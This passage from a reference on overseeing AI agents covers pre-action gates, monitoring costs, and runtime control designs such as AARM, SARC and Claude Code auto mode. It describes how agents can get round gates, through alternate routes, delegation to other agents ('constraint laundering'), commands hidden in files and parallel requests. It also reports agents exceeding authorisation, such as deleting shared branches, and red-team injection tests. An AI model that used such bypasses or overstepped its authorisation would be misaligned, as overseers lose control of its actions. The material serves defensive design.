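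A simple gate could have prevented most of the loss. According to the SEC, Knight had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones just before they left for the market. Such a check could have caught the problem without finding the faulty code, because a few hundred customer orders were producing millions of outgoing ones. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

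The EU's equivalent is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which has applied since 3 January 2018. Before an order goes out, a firm using trading algorithms must check it against limits on price, value and volume, and must cap the number of messages it sends. Staff can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The firm must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

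At its average rate of about 1,500 trades a second, Knight's system would have made some 7,400 trades before an alert arrived five seconds later, and someone would still have had to respond. The alert is meant to limit the damage from what the first check misses.

### Payments: skipping a check while fraud stays low

EU payment rules let a provider skip a check if the provider's record is good enough. When someone pays online, the bank or other payment provider must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires the payer to prove their identity with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone in their possession. This check is a gate, and it takes the payer time. The detailed rules are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since 14 September 2019.

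An exemption called transaction risk analysis lets the provider skip this step for a payment that looks low-risk. The provider must still analyse the payment in real time for warning signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware or an abnormal location. Every payment therefore gets a quick automatic check, and only some get the slower one.

The exemption is available only while the provider's fraud rate is at or below a ceiling, which becomes stricter as the amount rises:

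| Payment of up to | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This exemption isn't available for payments above €500. For card payments of up to €500, the ceiling on the fraud rate is €100 of fraud per €1 million of payments. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type, over a rolling period of 90 days. It includes payments whether or not they went through the extra step, and it counts stolen money even if the provider later recovers it.

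A provider whose fraud rate goes over a ceiling must report it to its regulator immediately, with the measures it plans to take. If the rate stays over for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts. It can start again once its rate has been at or below the ceiling for one quarter. For example, a provider whose card fraud rate rises from 0.05% to 0.08% and stays there loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 but keeps it for those up to €100. Auditors must review the provider's method and reported fraud rates at least once a year.

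The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation, on which Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in November 2025. Under the Commission's 2023 proposal, the European Banking Authority would draft new technical standards, including the exemptions, and the regulation itself would not set new ceilings. The ceilings could therefore change through those standards, so a provider should check which version is in force.

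### What carries over to AI systems

The check that Knight lacked is the easiest to copy. A company can limit the total value of an AI agent's payments per hour at the last step before the bank, in software that the agent can't alter. The limit works whatever caused the error, but it requires the order or payment to have a fixed format, with the amount in a known field. An email has no field for whether it is misleading, so a fixed rule can limit how many emails an agent sends but can't judge most of their content.

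The payment exemption is harder to apply elsewhere because it depends on measuring losses. Customers usually notice when money leaves their account, and the loss has an exact value. A rejected job applicant may never learn that the system made a mistake, and the employer may not either. A company that wants to relax a check because its error rate is low would first have to estimate that rate, for example by having people carefully review a random sample.

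Small volumes are another obstacle. If reviewers find no harmful decisions in a random sample, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by the number of cases reviewed. Showing a rate below 0.13% takes about 2,300 clean cases, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000. The assistant in the earlier example makes 20 credit decisions a day, so it would need almost four months to produce 2,300 cases and about four years to produce 30,000. Under the payment rules, rates are based on money rather than the number of decisions, but the difficulty is similar.

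An AI system can also change much faster than a quarterly average can show. If a provider replaces the model, the old model's error rate is weak evidence about the new one, so the company should restore the full check until it has enough new cases. The general idea still applies to AI systems, since a lighter check can depend on continued evidence and end automatically when the evidence worsens. The exact rules for switching are part of the sampling design.

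These laws leave most of the choice open for the company whose agents pay suppliers, write code and summarise meetings. Its bank must normally authenticate whoever starts a payment, but the 2018 rules let banks skip this for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure. The agent might then release money without any person confirming it, so the company would need its own check. Code changes on a private branch generally trigger none of the duties above. Meeting summaries don't either, unless managers use the agent to evaluate staff. That is a high-risk use under Annex III, and the oversight and logging duties would apply to it from December 2027.

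## Calculating which regime costs least

Where the law doesn't prescribe a regime, a company can choose one by comparing costs. The simple model below, which is this reference's own, estimates the average cost of one action if the company leaves it unchecked, monitors it or gates it.

The model needs nine numbers for each action class. The table uses invented figures for the three classes from the earlier example.

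| Symbol | Meaning | Supplier payment | Code change | Meeting summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an action is harmful | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| L | Loss from a harmful action that nobody stops | €20,000 | €200 | €2 |
| h | Share of that loss already beyond recovery when someone responds to an alert | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| m | Miss rate of the check | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a | False alarm rate of the check | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
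| k | Cost of one check | €0.05 | €0.05 | €0.05 |
| d | Cost of delaying one action | €0.50 | €0.50 | €0.50 |
| F | Cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action | €15 | €15 | €15 |
| I | Cost of investigating a false alert | €5 | €5 | €5 |

An h of 0.9 for payments means staff usually respond to an alert after the bank has released the money, and the company then recovers about a tenth of it. Code changes have a low h because most are still on the branch when someone responds.

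### The two rules

With no check, an action costs pL on average, where p is the chance of harm and L is the loss. For a payment, this is 0.001 × €20,000, or €20.

Monitoring adds the cost of the check. If the check misses a harmful action, the company loses the full amount. If the check catches it, the company still loses the share h. Some harmless actions also set off false alerts, which someone has to investigate. The average cost is:

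k + pmL + p(1 − m)hL + (1 − p)aI

A gate costs k as well, plus the delay. It stops the harmful actions it catches before they cause any loss, so only the missed ones cost anything. But a false alarm now blocks a harmless action, which costs F instead of I:

k + d + pmL + (1 − p)aF

Subtracting one from the other gives the first rule. Gating is cheaper than monitoring when:

p(1 − m)hL > d + (1 − p)a(F − I)

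The left side is the loss that monitoring would catch too late to prevent. The right side is the delay the gate adds plus the extra cost of each false alarm. The cost of the check cancels out because it is the same in both regimes.

The second rule compares monitoring with no check in the same way. Monitoring every action is cheaper than monitoring none when:

p(1 − m)(1 − h)L > k + (1 − p)aI

The left side is the loss that monitoring can still prevent, and the right side is the cost of the checks and false alerts.

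The two rules don't settle the choice if monitoring costs more than both the gate and no check, as it may when it nearly always comes too late. The company then has to compare the gate with no check directly, and the gate is cheaper when p(1 − m)L is more than k + d + (1 − p)aF.

Factories have used a version of the second rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised them to inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of letting a defect through, and otherwise to inspect none. The second rule reduces to Deming's, p > k/L, if the check makes no errors and always comes in time. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats Deming's example of a television maker that tested every circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a repair $30, so testing would have paid if more than 1% of circuits were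 defective. Only 0.015% were, so the maker was wasting about $17.76 on each television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so checking every transaction was worthwhile even though only one in 1,000 contained a mistake.

### Results for the three classes

For a supplier payment, the left side of the first rule is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × €20,000, or €14.40. The right side is €0.50 for the delay plus about €0.20 for false alarms, so the company should gate payments.

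| Average per action | Supplier payment | Code change | Meeting summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that monitoring would catch too late | €14.40 | €0.08 | €0.02 |
| What a gate adds to the cost of monitoring | €0.70 | €0.70 | €0.70 |
| Loss that monitoring can still prevent | €1.60 | €1.52 | €0.02 |
| Cost of checks and false alerts | €0.15 | €0.15 | €0.15 |
| Total cost with no check | €20.00 | €2.00 | €0.04 |
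| Total cost with monitoring | €18.55 | €0.63 | €0.17 |
| Total cost with a gate | €4.85 | €1.25 | €0.85 |
| Cheapest regime | Gate | Monitor every change | No check |

Meeting summaries are the most likely to be wrong, but their errors cost so little that checking for them costs more than it saves. For code changes, a gate would be better than no checking but would cost about twice as much as monitoring.

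### Where the answers change

Most of these inputs would be guesses in practice, so it matters how far they can move before the answer changes.

For payments, h and p can change a lot before the gate stops being the cheapest choice. The gate costs less than monitoring unless h falls below about 0.044, which would require staff to deal with nearly every alert before the bank releases the money at 17:00. If h stays at 0.9, p can fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000 before the gate stops being worthwhile. Below that, having no check is cheapest. Monitoring is never cheapest at that h, because it recovers only a tenth of the losses it detects.

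A company would need a lot of evidence to drop the gate on these grounds. By the rule of thumb from the previous section (three divided by the number of clean cases), the company would need about 56,000 payments without a harmful one to show that p is below 1 in 19,000.

For code changes, monitoring costs least when p is between about 0.1% and 8.5%. A gate costs less than monitoring if h rises above 0.44. A merge could easily have an h that high, so the company should treat merges as a separate class with their own cost calculation.

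Monitoring the summaries would pay for itself only if at least one in six were harmful, or if a harmful one cost more than about €18.50. Raising h alone wouldn't be enough, because even if staff could always correct a summary in time, monitoring would prevent about 3 cents of loss per summary and cost 15 cents.

The type of check has a large effect on k and d. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares a language-model monitor with a method that reads the agent's internal activity. One call to the monitor took 33 seconds, while the agent's own turn took 5.8 to 30 seconds, depending on the model. The monitor also used at least four times as much compute as the agent. Scoring an action from the internal activity took less than a tenth of a second.

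With a check that fast, d could be close to zero. A gate on code changes would still cost more than monitoring, because blocking a good change costs €10 more than investigating a false alert. An expensive check would affect the second rule instead, but monitoring code changes would remain worthwhile until each check cost about €1.42.

### Why a random sample is never the cheapest

Suppose the company monitors a random share s of its code changes. The average cost is then:

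(1 − s) × €2.00 + s × €0.63

The average cost falls in a straight line as the share of changes checked rises, by about 1.4 cents per change for each extra percentage point. It is €1.86 with 10% checked, €1.31 with half checked and €0.63 with all checked. So if checking some of the changes saves money, checking all of them saves the most. For summaries, the average cost rises with the share checked, so the cheapest share is zero. The average cost of a sampled gate also changes in a straight line with the share held, so holding one payment in 50 would only cut it from €20.00 to €19.70.

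Other models give similar results. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the benefits to a worker and an institution change linearly with the share of a task they give to an AI, so the best share is usually all or nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, find that partial review of an agent's actions is best only when the harm from an action is smaller than the cost of reviewing it and errors propagate.

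Choosing the riskiest cases splits the class into two classes with different values of p or L, so it isn't random sampling. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has a worked example of an AI that lets guests in through a smart lock. Asking a person at the two steps where a violation is likely subtracts 6 points in total, while never asking leads to expected penalties of 62 points. Asking at the other steps would subtract points without preventing anything.

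A company therefore needs some other reason to check a random share. The most common is probably that it can't check everything. In that case it should start with the class where each check saves the most. Gating a payment saves €15.15 on average and monitoring a code change saves €1.37, so if the checks take equally long, it should check payments first. If it then has capacity for only some code changes, selecting them at random at least gives each one a chance of being checked.

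The company can also use a sample to estimate p. If it produces 10,000 summaries a year, checking 100 of them costs about €13 more than checking none. In return, the company has a chance of noticing if the error rate has risen from one in 50 to one in five, which would make monitoring every summary worth the cost. Deming's rule has the same exception. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's quality is stable.

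As the handover example showed, a sample misses most individual errors. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calculates how little sampling helps a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with a record of three defects per million. Without inspection, a day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. If inspectors examine 260 parts and find no defects, that chance rises only to 99.7%.

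The last reason is deterrence. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in those. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and 69% over three. Under their rule, a firm will comply when compliance costs less than the expected penalty.

The same reasoning applies to suppliers who send false invoices. Suppose a supplier would gain €500 from a false invoice and lose €5,000 of future business if the company found out. The supplier has no reason to try if the chance of detection is above 10%. If checks miss 20% of false invoices, the company would have to check at least one invoice in eight to reach that chance. Checks deter only people who know about them and care about the penalty, so checking more invoices won't stop an AI model from misreading them.

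### A second test for severe harm

An average is a poor guide when the harm is rare and severe. In an average, one loss of €10 million counts the same as 1,000 losses of €10,000, even if the single loss would bankrupt the company. An average can also make almost any risk look acceptable if the chance is small enough. Besanson shows this for an AI system that collects a reward for a risky action and pays a penalty when the action breaks a rule. If the reward is €1 and the penalty €1 million, the risky action has a positive average payoff whenever the chance of a violation is below about one in a million. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold but does not remove it.

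The second test is therefore a cap on the expected number of severe events per year. With a gate, this is the number of actions per year times p times m. If p is 0.00001, a million actions a year would include 10 harmful ones on average, and a gate with a miss rate of 0.2 would let two of them through. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 86%.

If the company can accept only one such event every ten years, the gate would need a miss rate of 1%, or the agent would have to be limited to 50,000 of these actions a year. If neither is possible, the company has to remove the agent's permission to take the action, even if the cost comparison favours a gate.

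For this test, the company should use the highest p that its evidence can't rule out. Even after 30,000 clean cases, p could be close to 1 in 10,000, and the same gate would then let through about 20 severe events a year.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of limits for agents that rely on possibly outdated stored facts, such as a customer's address. Its gate lets an action go ahead only if the expected loss and the probability of a serious loss are both low enough. The paper also proves, for a simple case, that the best choice can change twice as the stakes rise. At low stakes the agent should go ahead, and at higher stakes it should check the fact first. If the stakes are higher still and the check is imperfect, it should refuse without checking, because even a pass would leave too much doubt.

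The payment example also has such a point. A payment that has passed the gate still has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of being harmful. If refusing a payment costs the company €15, making one that has passed is worthwhile only when the possible loss is below about €73,000. Refusing a very large payment would probably cost much more than €15, so the real limit would be higher.

Wang and colleagues tested their gate on simulated tasks. When the agent checked every fact it could, 28% of cases still ended in harm. With the gate, which could also refuse, this fell to 7%. But the gate allowed only 44% of actions, compared with 63% when the agent checked everything.

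### Other attempts to price oversight

Several published models have a similar structure but assign widely different penalties to a missed harm. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigns 1 point for sending a safe action to a person and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. On a set of 125 actions by a coding agent, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything to a person, partly because about a quarter of the actions should have been blocked. Letting everything through would incur about 14.5 points per action, compared with about 0.6 for sending everything to a person. Harmful actions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme penalty would also change the result.

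Besanson treats a missed violation as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. In his example, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% is worthwhile if it cuts the rate of missed violations by more than 0.04 percentage points. This threshold is correct only if both rates are shares of all actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the miss rate is a share of the harmful ones, the miss rate would have to fall by about 40 percentage points. It is therefore important to check which kind of rate a published threshold uses before borrowing it.

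At the other extreme, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) presents a business case in which each error costs only twice as much as having a person handle the case. It assumes that 3% of the automated actions are wrong, at a cost of €101,342 a year, and that supervision costs 20% of the avoided labour cost, or €337,808. These assumed figures might suit an agent that sorts routine requests, but would be far too low for one that pays suppliers. The calculation also can't show whether more supervision would reduce errors, because it sets the two amounts as separate percentages.

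A better source for p is the company's own records. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses the logs of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. Its cost formula includes one cost for a decision the agent makes alone, a higher cost for one it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. Passing on a decision therefore lowers the expected cost when the agent's chance of error times the penalty exceeds the difference between the two costs. The formula assumes that the person makes no mistakes.

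Pal and Bhattacharya estimated the chance of error from how often the most common next step had followed in the past. For a simulated agent that always chose this step, the estimate was on average within 3.4 percentage points of the actual accuracy. But they counted a step as correct if it matched what had happened next, and an unusual step isn't necessarily harmful. About 12.5% of decisions were also of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the records. Even if none of those cases had an error, that wouldn't be nearly enough evidence to stop gating payments.

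If nobody can agree on L, the cost of an error, the company can set a reliability target instead. *READY or Not* (2026) looks for the policy that sends the fewest cases to people while still meeting such a target. The target still implies a price for errors, because by setting it the company decides how much it will pay for review to avoid one more error.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that errors often occur together. A faulty update can cause hundreds of harmful actions in one day, producing more alerts than staff can handle in time, so a larger share of the losses becomes unrecoverable when losses are highest. The check may also miss the same cases that the agent gets wrong, especially if both use the same underlying model. Two checks that each miss 20% of harmful actions would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they missed the same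 actions.

A check can also fail to run, and m should include those failures. Besanson simulated such failures with batches of 1,000 purchase orders. With no check before the action, about 27 orders per batch broke a strict rule. A gate that worked perfectly let none of these through, but one that missed 10% of violations and failed to run 5% of the time let through 3.7 per batch.

The model treats m as fixed, although it can get worse as people have more to review. Turan simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 cases and then increasingly careless. When the system sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them. These numbers are only illustrative, because Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it. They do show how checking everything could be worse than checking less.

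Finally, L depends on whose losses the company counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing firms consider only the liability they face, and will spend as little as possible on verification if nobody makes them pay for failures. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that firms can also verify too much. In its model, when all firms verify more, production and wages rise, which lowers the return each owner expected. If there is no risk that all firms share, slightly less verification would then be better for society. This result is about whole economies, and it doesn't justify a single company ignoring the people its system affects. If a lender wrongly refuses a loan, most of the loss may fall on the applicant, so a lender that counts only its own lost interest will set L too low.

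## Gating: holding an action until a check passes

In the cost comparison, gating was the cheapest way to check supplier payments. A real gate saves that money only if no payment can bypass it and its check catches most bad payments. It also needs a sensible fallback for when the check is unavailable.

### From request to release

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out what software must do to control an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier €3,400. A gate that followed this specification would handle the request roughly like this:

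1. It intercepts the request before the bank receives it. The request states the tool, the operation, the supplier, the amount and the person the agent is acting for.
2. It gathers context, such as what the user originally asked for, what the agent has already done in this session and which data it has read. For a payment, it would also need the invoice and the purchase order.
3. It evaluates the request and its context against the company's rules and the user's apparent intention.
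4. It decides what to do.
5. It records the request, the context, the decision and the reason in a cryptographically signed receipt, so that an auditor can detect later changes.
6. If the decision is to allow the payment, it releases the payment to the bank and adds the outcome to the record.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In an experiment by Ferrando, an agent was allowed to report on a security incident only after the application had recorded an approval for that incident. When the gate had full information, it blocked all six improper requests and allowed both proper ones. Ferrando then removed the labels that linked each approval to its incident, and the gate let one improper report through because it treated approval for one incident as approval for another. When the gate received only the reporting requests and no record of approvals, it blocked both proper reports.

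The evidence must also come from a source the agent can't write to. In one of the improper requests, the agent claimed to have approval, and the gate ignored the claim. A payment gate should likewise look up the purchase order itself, because an agent that has misread an invoice will describe it wrongly.

### Seeing an action and holding it

Ferrando distinguishes between software that only observes an action and software that holds it until a check returns a verdict. The two can look the same in a log. A message labelled "before" may arrive ahead of the action, but if nothing holds the action, it will go ahead whatever the check finds.

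A buyer can test whether a gate blocks actions. Errico suggests setting a rule that denies a certain action, submitting that action, and confirming that it had no effect and that the gate produced a receipt for the denial. An alert alone would prove only that the software had detected the action.

A gate must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. If it blocks a payment, it should record the attempt, but the money hasn't moved. Ferrando points out that a monitor that treats every forbidden attempt as a permanent violation may reject all later requests, including good ones. The gate should instead check whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened so far. Clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection is unsafe because it could also erase an approval or the withdrawal of one.

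A gate that checks actions in parallel can let an agent exceed a limit. Suppose the agent may pay out up to €10,000 a day and submits two payments of €6,000 at the same moment. Neither check counts the other payment, so both go out. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents unsafe effects therefore assumes that the gate checks and releases actions one at a time. A parallel gate would have to reserve the money while it checks.

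### Five possible decisions

A gate can do more than allow or block. Errico requires five decisions, shown here with invented examples:

| Decision | What the gate does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Releases the action unchanged | The supplier is on the approved list and the invoice matches the order |
| Deny | Blocks the action | The supplier isn't on the list |
| Modify | Changes the action before releasing it | The agent asked for an instant payment, and the gate moves it to the 17:00 run |
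| Ask a person | Holds the action until someone approves it | The payment is above €5,000 |
| Defer | Holds the action until the gate has enough information | The system that stores purchase orders hasn't responded yet |

The last two both make the action wait, but for different reasons. A person has to judge the €5,000 payment even though no information is missing. The deferred payment is waiting for a purchase order and may not need a person once it arrives. Errico requires a gate to defer an action when a rule depends on missing information or when two rules of equal priority conflict. Any action that depends on a deferred one must also wait, while unrelated actions can continue. The specification also limits the number of deferred actions per session. Once that limit is reached, the gate must deny any further action it would otherwise defer.

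Changing an action can introduce new problems. In Besanson's design, if a human reviewer changes an action, the gate checks it again before releasing it. The gate should also recheck any action that it changes itself.

### Every route must pass through the gate

A gate on the payment tool is of little use if the agent can also reach the bank's website through a browser. Besanson therefore requires that no executable action can bypass the checks. A hidden route around the checks violates this requirement, even if every action sent through it so far would have passed them.

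How hard a gate is to bypass depends on where it sits. Errico compares four positions, including a gateway, the agent's own software and the operating system. A gateway is a separate server between the agent and its tools. It is hard to avoid if the network forces all tool traffic through it, but it misses shell commands and direct database connections. A gate inside the agent's own software has the most context, but any code that calls a tool directly skips it. A gate in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it receives only low-level events such as "open a connection" or "write to a file". It can therefore block a known bad address but can't tell whether an email fits what the user asked for. Errico recommends the operating system gate only as a backstop.

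The fourth position is for agents that another company hosts. The vendor has to call the customer's check before each action and wait for the answer, and the customer has to trust the vendor to do so. A customer without this option can still put a gate on its own systems that the agent uses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* working group now develops the specification, which may make it easier for customers to demand that vendors call their checks.

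For payments, the most reliable arrangement is to give the bank login only to the gate. The agent then can't make a payment by any other route, because it has no login. Besanson considers the agent's prompt the weakest place for a rule, since the model may not follow it.

An agent can also get around a gate by using other agents. If it may not delete records but can ask a second agent to delete them, the rule has no effect. Besanson calls this constraint laundering, and proposes that the second agent inherit the first one's restrictions and act only with permissions that every agent in the chain holds.

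### When the check is unavailable

Errico's specification forbids any mode that lets actions bypass evaluation, and requires a deferred action to be denied if it times out. It isn't entirely consistent, because its description of gates inside the agent's software lists failing open as a possible setting. A buyer should therefore ask what a product does when its checker fails, and test this by switching the checker off.

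A gate that fails closed stops all payments while it is down, so 0.1% downtime blocks payments for about 43 minutes a month. An outage at 10:00 does the company almost no harm, but one at 16:50 could delay a whole day's payments. Failing open can be much more harmful, partly because it lets anyone who can crash or overload the check switch it off at will.

Refusing an action is safe only when doing nothing is safe. For example, an agent might disconnect infected computers from a company's network. If its gate fails closed, the infection spreads while the agent waits, but if the gate fails open, the agent could mistakenly disconnect every server. A better fallback would be a fixed rule that the gate can apply without the checker. The gate could call an engineer and, in the meantime, let the agent disconnect up to five office computers but no servers. The standard handover rule in the first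 section's phone network is a fallback of this kind.

A fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* by Anthropic describes a gate for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the gate stops the agent and escalates to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

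### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Designers disagree about what kind of check a gate should use. Besanson argues for fixed rules about things software can read directly, such as amounts, identities and the source of a document. He says a check shouldn't take longer than the action it examines, and he describes a check that needs another language-model call as "structurally suspect". Such a call can double the time each step takes. It is also unpredictable in the same way as the agent, so it might approve a payment and later block an identical one. If a check has to interpret language, he would train a small classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input.

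Anthropic uses a language model in its gate because many of the harms it wants to prevent depend on what the user meant. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. A fixed rule can detect the deletion but not whether the user wanted it, so a rule against all such deletions would also block users who had asked for them. Agents can also hide an action's effect, for example by writing commands to a file and then running the file, and a rule that checks only the last command would miss this.

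Anthropic's design deals with part of Besanson's objection. The model in the gate receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanation of why a deletion is safe therefore can't influence the gate's decision, and instructions an attacker planted in a web page don't reach the gate directly. When Anthropic included this material, the gate did worse in tests. The gate can still give different answers to similar cases.

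How much the delay matters depends on the action. A payment scheduled for 17:00 can wait three seconds for a model to check it, but a coding agent may take hundreds of small steps, and the delays would add up. A stronger reason than speed to prefer rules is that engineers can test them exhaustively and explain each result to an auditor. A rule's mistakes are also consistent, which helps testers find them but lets an attacker rely on them.

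In practice the two sides overlap. Claude Code's gate uses fixed lists to let through actions such as reading and searching files, and the model judges the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds "hard denies", which are actions the gate should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Anthropic also now gives the model facts that software can establish, such as whether the destination of some code is public or private.

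A company can do the same with payments. Fixed rules can check whether the payee is on the approved list, check the amount, and check whether someone has already paid the invoice. A model can then compare the invoice's description with the purchase order. If either check fails, the gate should hold the payment. The model should never be able to overrule a fixed rule.

### A simulated test of fixed rules

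Besanson tested his framework, SARC, on simulated purchase orders, running the simulation 50 times with 1,000 orders and different random numbers each time. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and the agent was supposed to slow down once 24-hour spending reached €475,000. The agent's goal was to spend as much as possible, which gave it a reason to break all three rules.

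Besanson compared SARC with four other arrangements: auditing orders only afterwards, filtering the agent's text output, putting a simple rule in the workflow's code, and using a policy engine, which is general-purpose software for applying written rules. The table gives averages per 1,000 orders.

| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Times over the spending limit | Cases sent to a person |
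|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Workflow rule | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| Policy engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

With exact rules, neither SARC, the policy engine nor the simple workflow rule let through a large order without approval. This result depended on checking orders before they went out. SARC did better on the spending limit because it slowed the agent down once spending passed it. Besanson acknowledges that a policy engine with the same response would probably do as well.

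He then made the gate imperfect. When it missed 10% of violations, 2.5 large orders per 1,000 went out without approval. When it caught every violation while running but failed to run 5% of the time, the rate was 1.2 per 1,000. With both faults, it was 3.7 per 1,000, the figure given in the previous section.

These results are close to what simple multiplication predicts, since 10% of 26.8 is 2.7. The remaining violations depend on both the gate's errors and how often the agent tries to break a rule. If the agent attempted twice as many forbidden orders, an imperfect gate would let through about twice as many. Besanson concludes that the violations depend on the gate's errors rather than on how often the agent could break a rule, but the test with faults kept the rate of attempts constant, so it couldn't have shown whether that rate matters.

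A simulation like this can show what follows from a design's assumptions and expose gaps, such as the 129 new suppliers that the workflow rule never sent for review. It can't show how often a real gate misses a bad order, because Besanson chose the miss rate himself. He also chose the delays, from 0 milliseconds for the audit to 21 for SARC, and assumed that the output filter would catch a quarter of the large orders. The faults only made the gate miss violations, so the test didn't measure false alarms, and no one attacked the system. The next steps Besanson names are tests against attackers and a trial alongside a real agent.

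### Measured error rates for a model in the gate

Anthropic has published error rates for the model in Claude Code's gate, which it calls auto mode. Anthropic first tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Claude Code in employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarm rate |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% miss rate |
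| Artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation | 1,000 | 5.7% miss rate |

The gate reaches the low false alarm rate by re-examining whatever a quick first check flags, at the cost of more misses.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The gate may be worse at catching those.

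In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a PR is a request to merge code) as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Because the main reason for using a model is to judge consent, and it can misjudge it, a fixed rule that requires explicit permission may be safer for actions like this.

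In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in their real work. Using such obvious commands also probably helped auto mode more than the testers.

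Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to write attacks that would get past the gate. The gate's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement is less likely to come only from fixes for known attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

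Another test from the same report provides little evidence of how well the gate works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts on each model succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with no permission checks.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable test result. Across 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in managing software systems, auto mode had a miss rate of 81%. Many of the risky changes never reached the model, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. Anthropic allows this because users can review and undo such edits. That holds for ordinary code, but saving a settings file can immediately change a running system.

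The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% differ partly because the tests used different actions, and partly because the test with the 81% rate included actions that bypassed the check. A company can't use any of these rates in the cost model as m, the miss rate for supplier payments. It has to measure m on its own payments, counting every route by which a payment can leave.

### Delay and false alarms over a whole task

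Small delays add up when an agent takes many steps in a row. Over 200 actions, a check that takes 50 milliseconds adds 10 seconds, and one that takes 3 seconds adds 10 minutes. The 33-second monitor in *The Agent Knew* would add almost two hours. The software around the check adds little delay by comparison. In Ferrando's measurements, a monitor that answered immediately added about 0.3 milliseconds per action.

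False alarms add up too. If the false alarm rate is 0.5%, the chance that 200 harmless actions all pass is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the gate stops 63% of such runs at least once. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured, it would stop 55%. To interrupt no more than one run in ten, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%.

These figures assume that false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster in unusual tasks, so fewer runs would have any, but some would have several. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, only about one in 80,000 runs of 200 harmless actions would reach the limit of three blocks in a row. When a session does reach it, the likely explanations are an agent that keeps trying something forbidden or a rule that doesn't suit the task.

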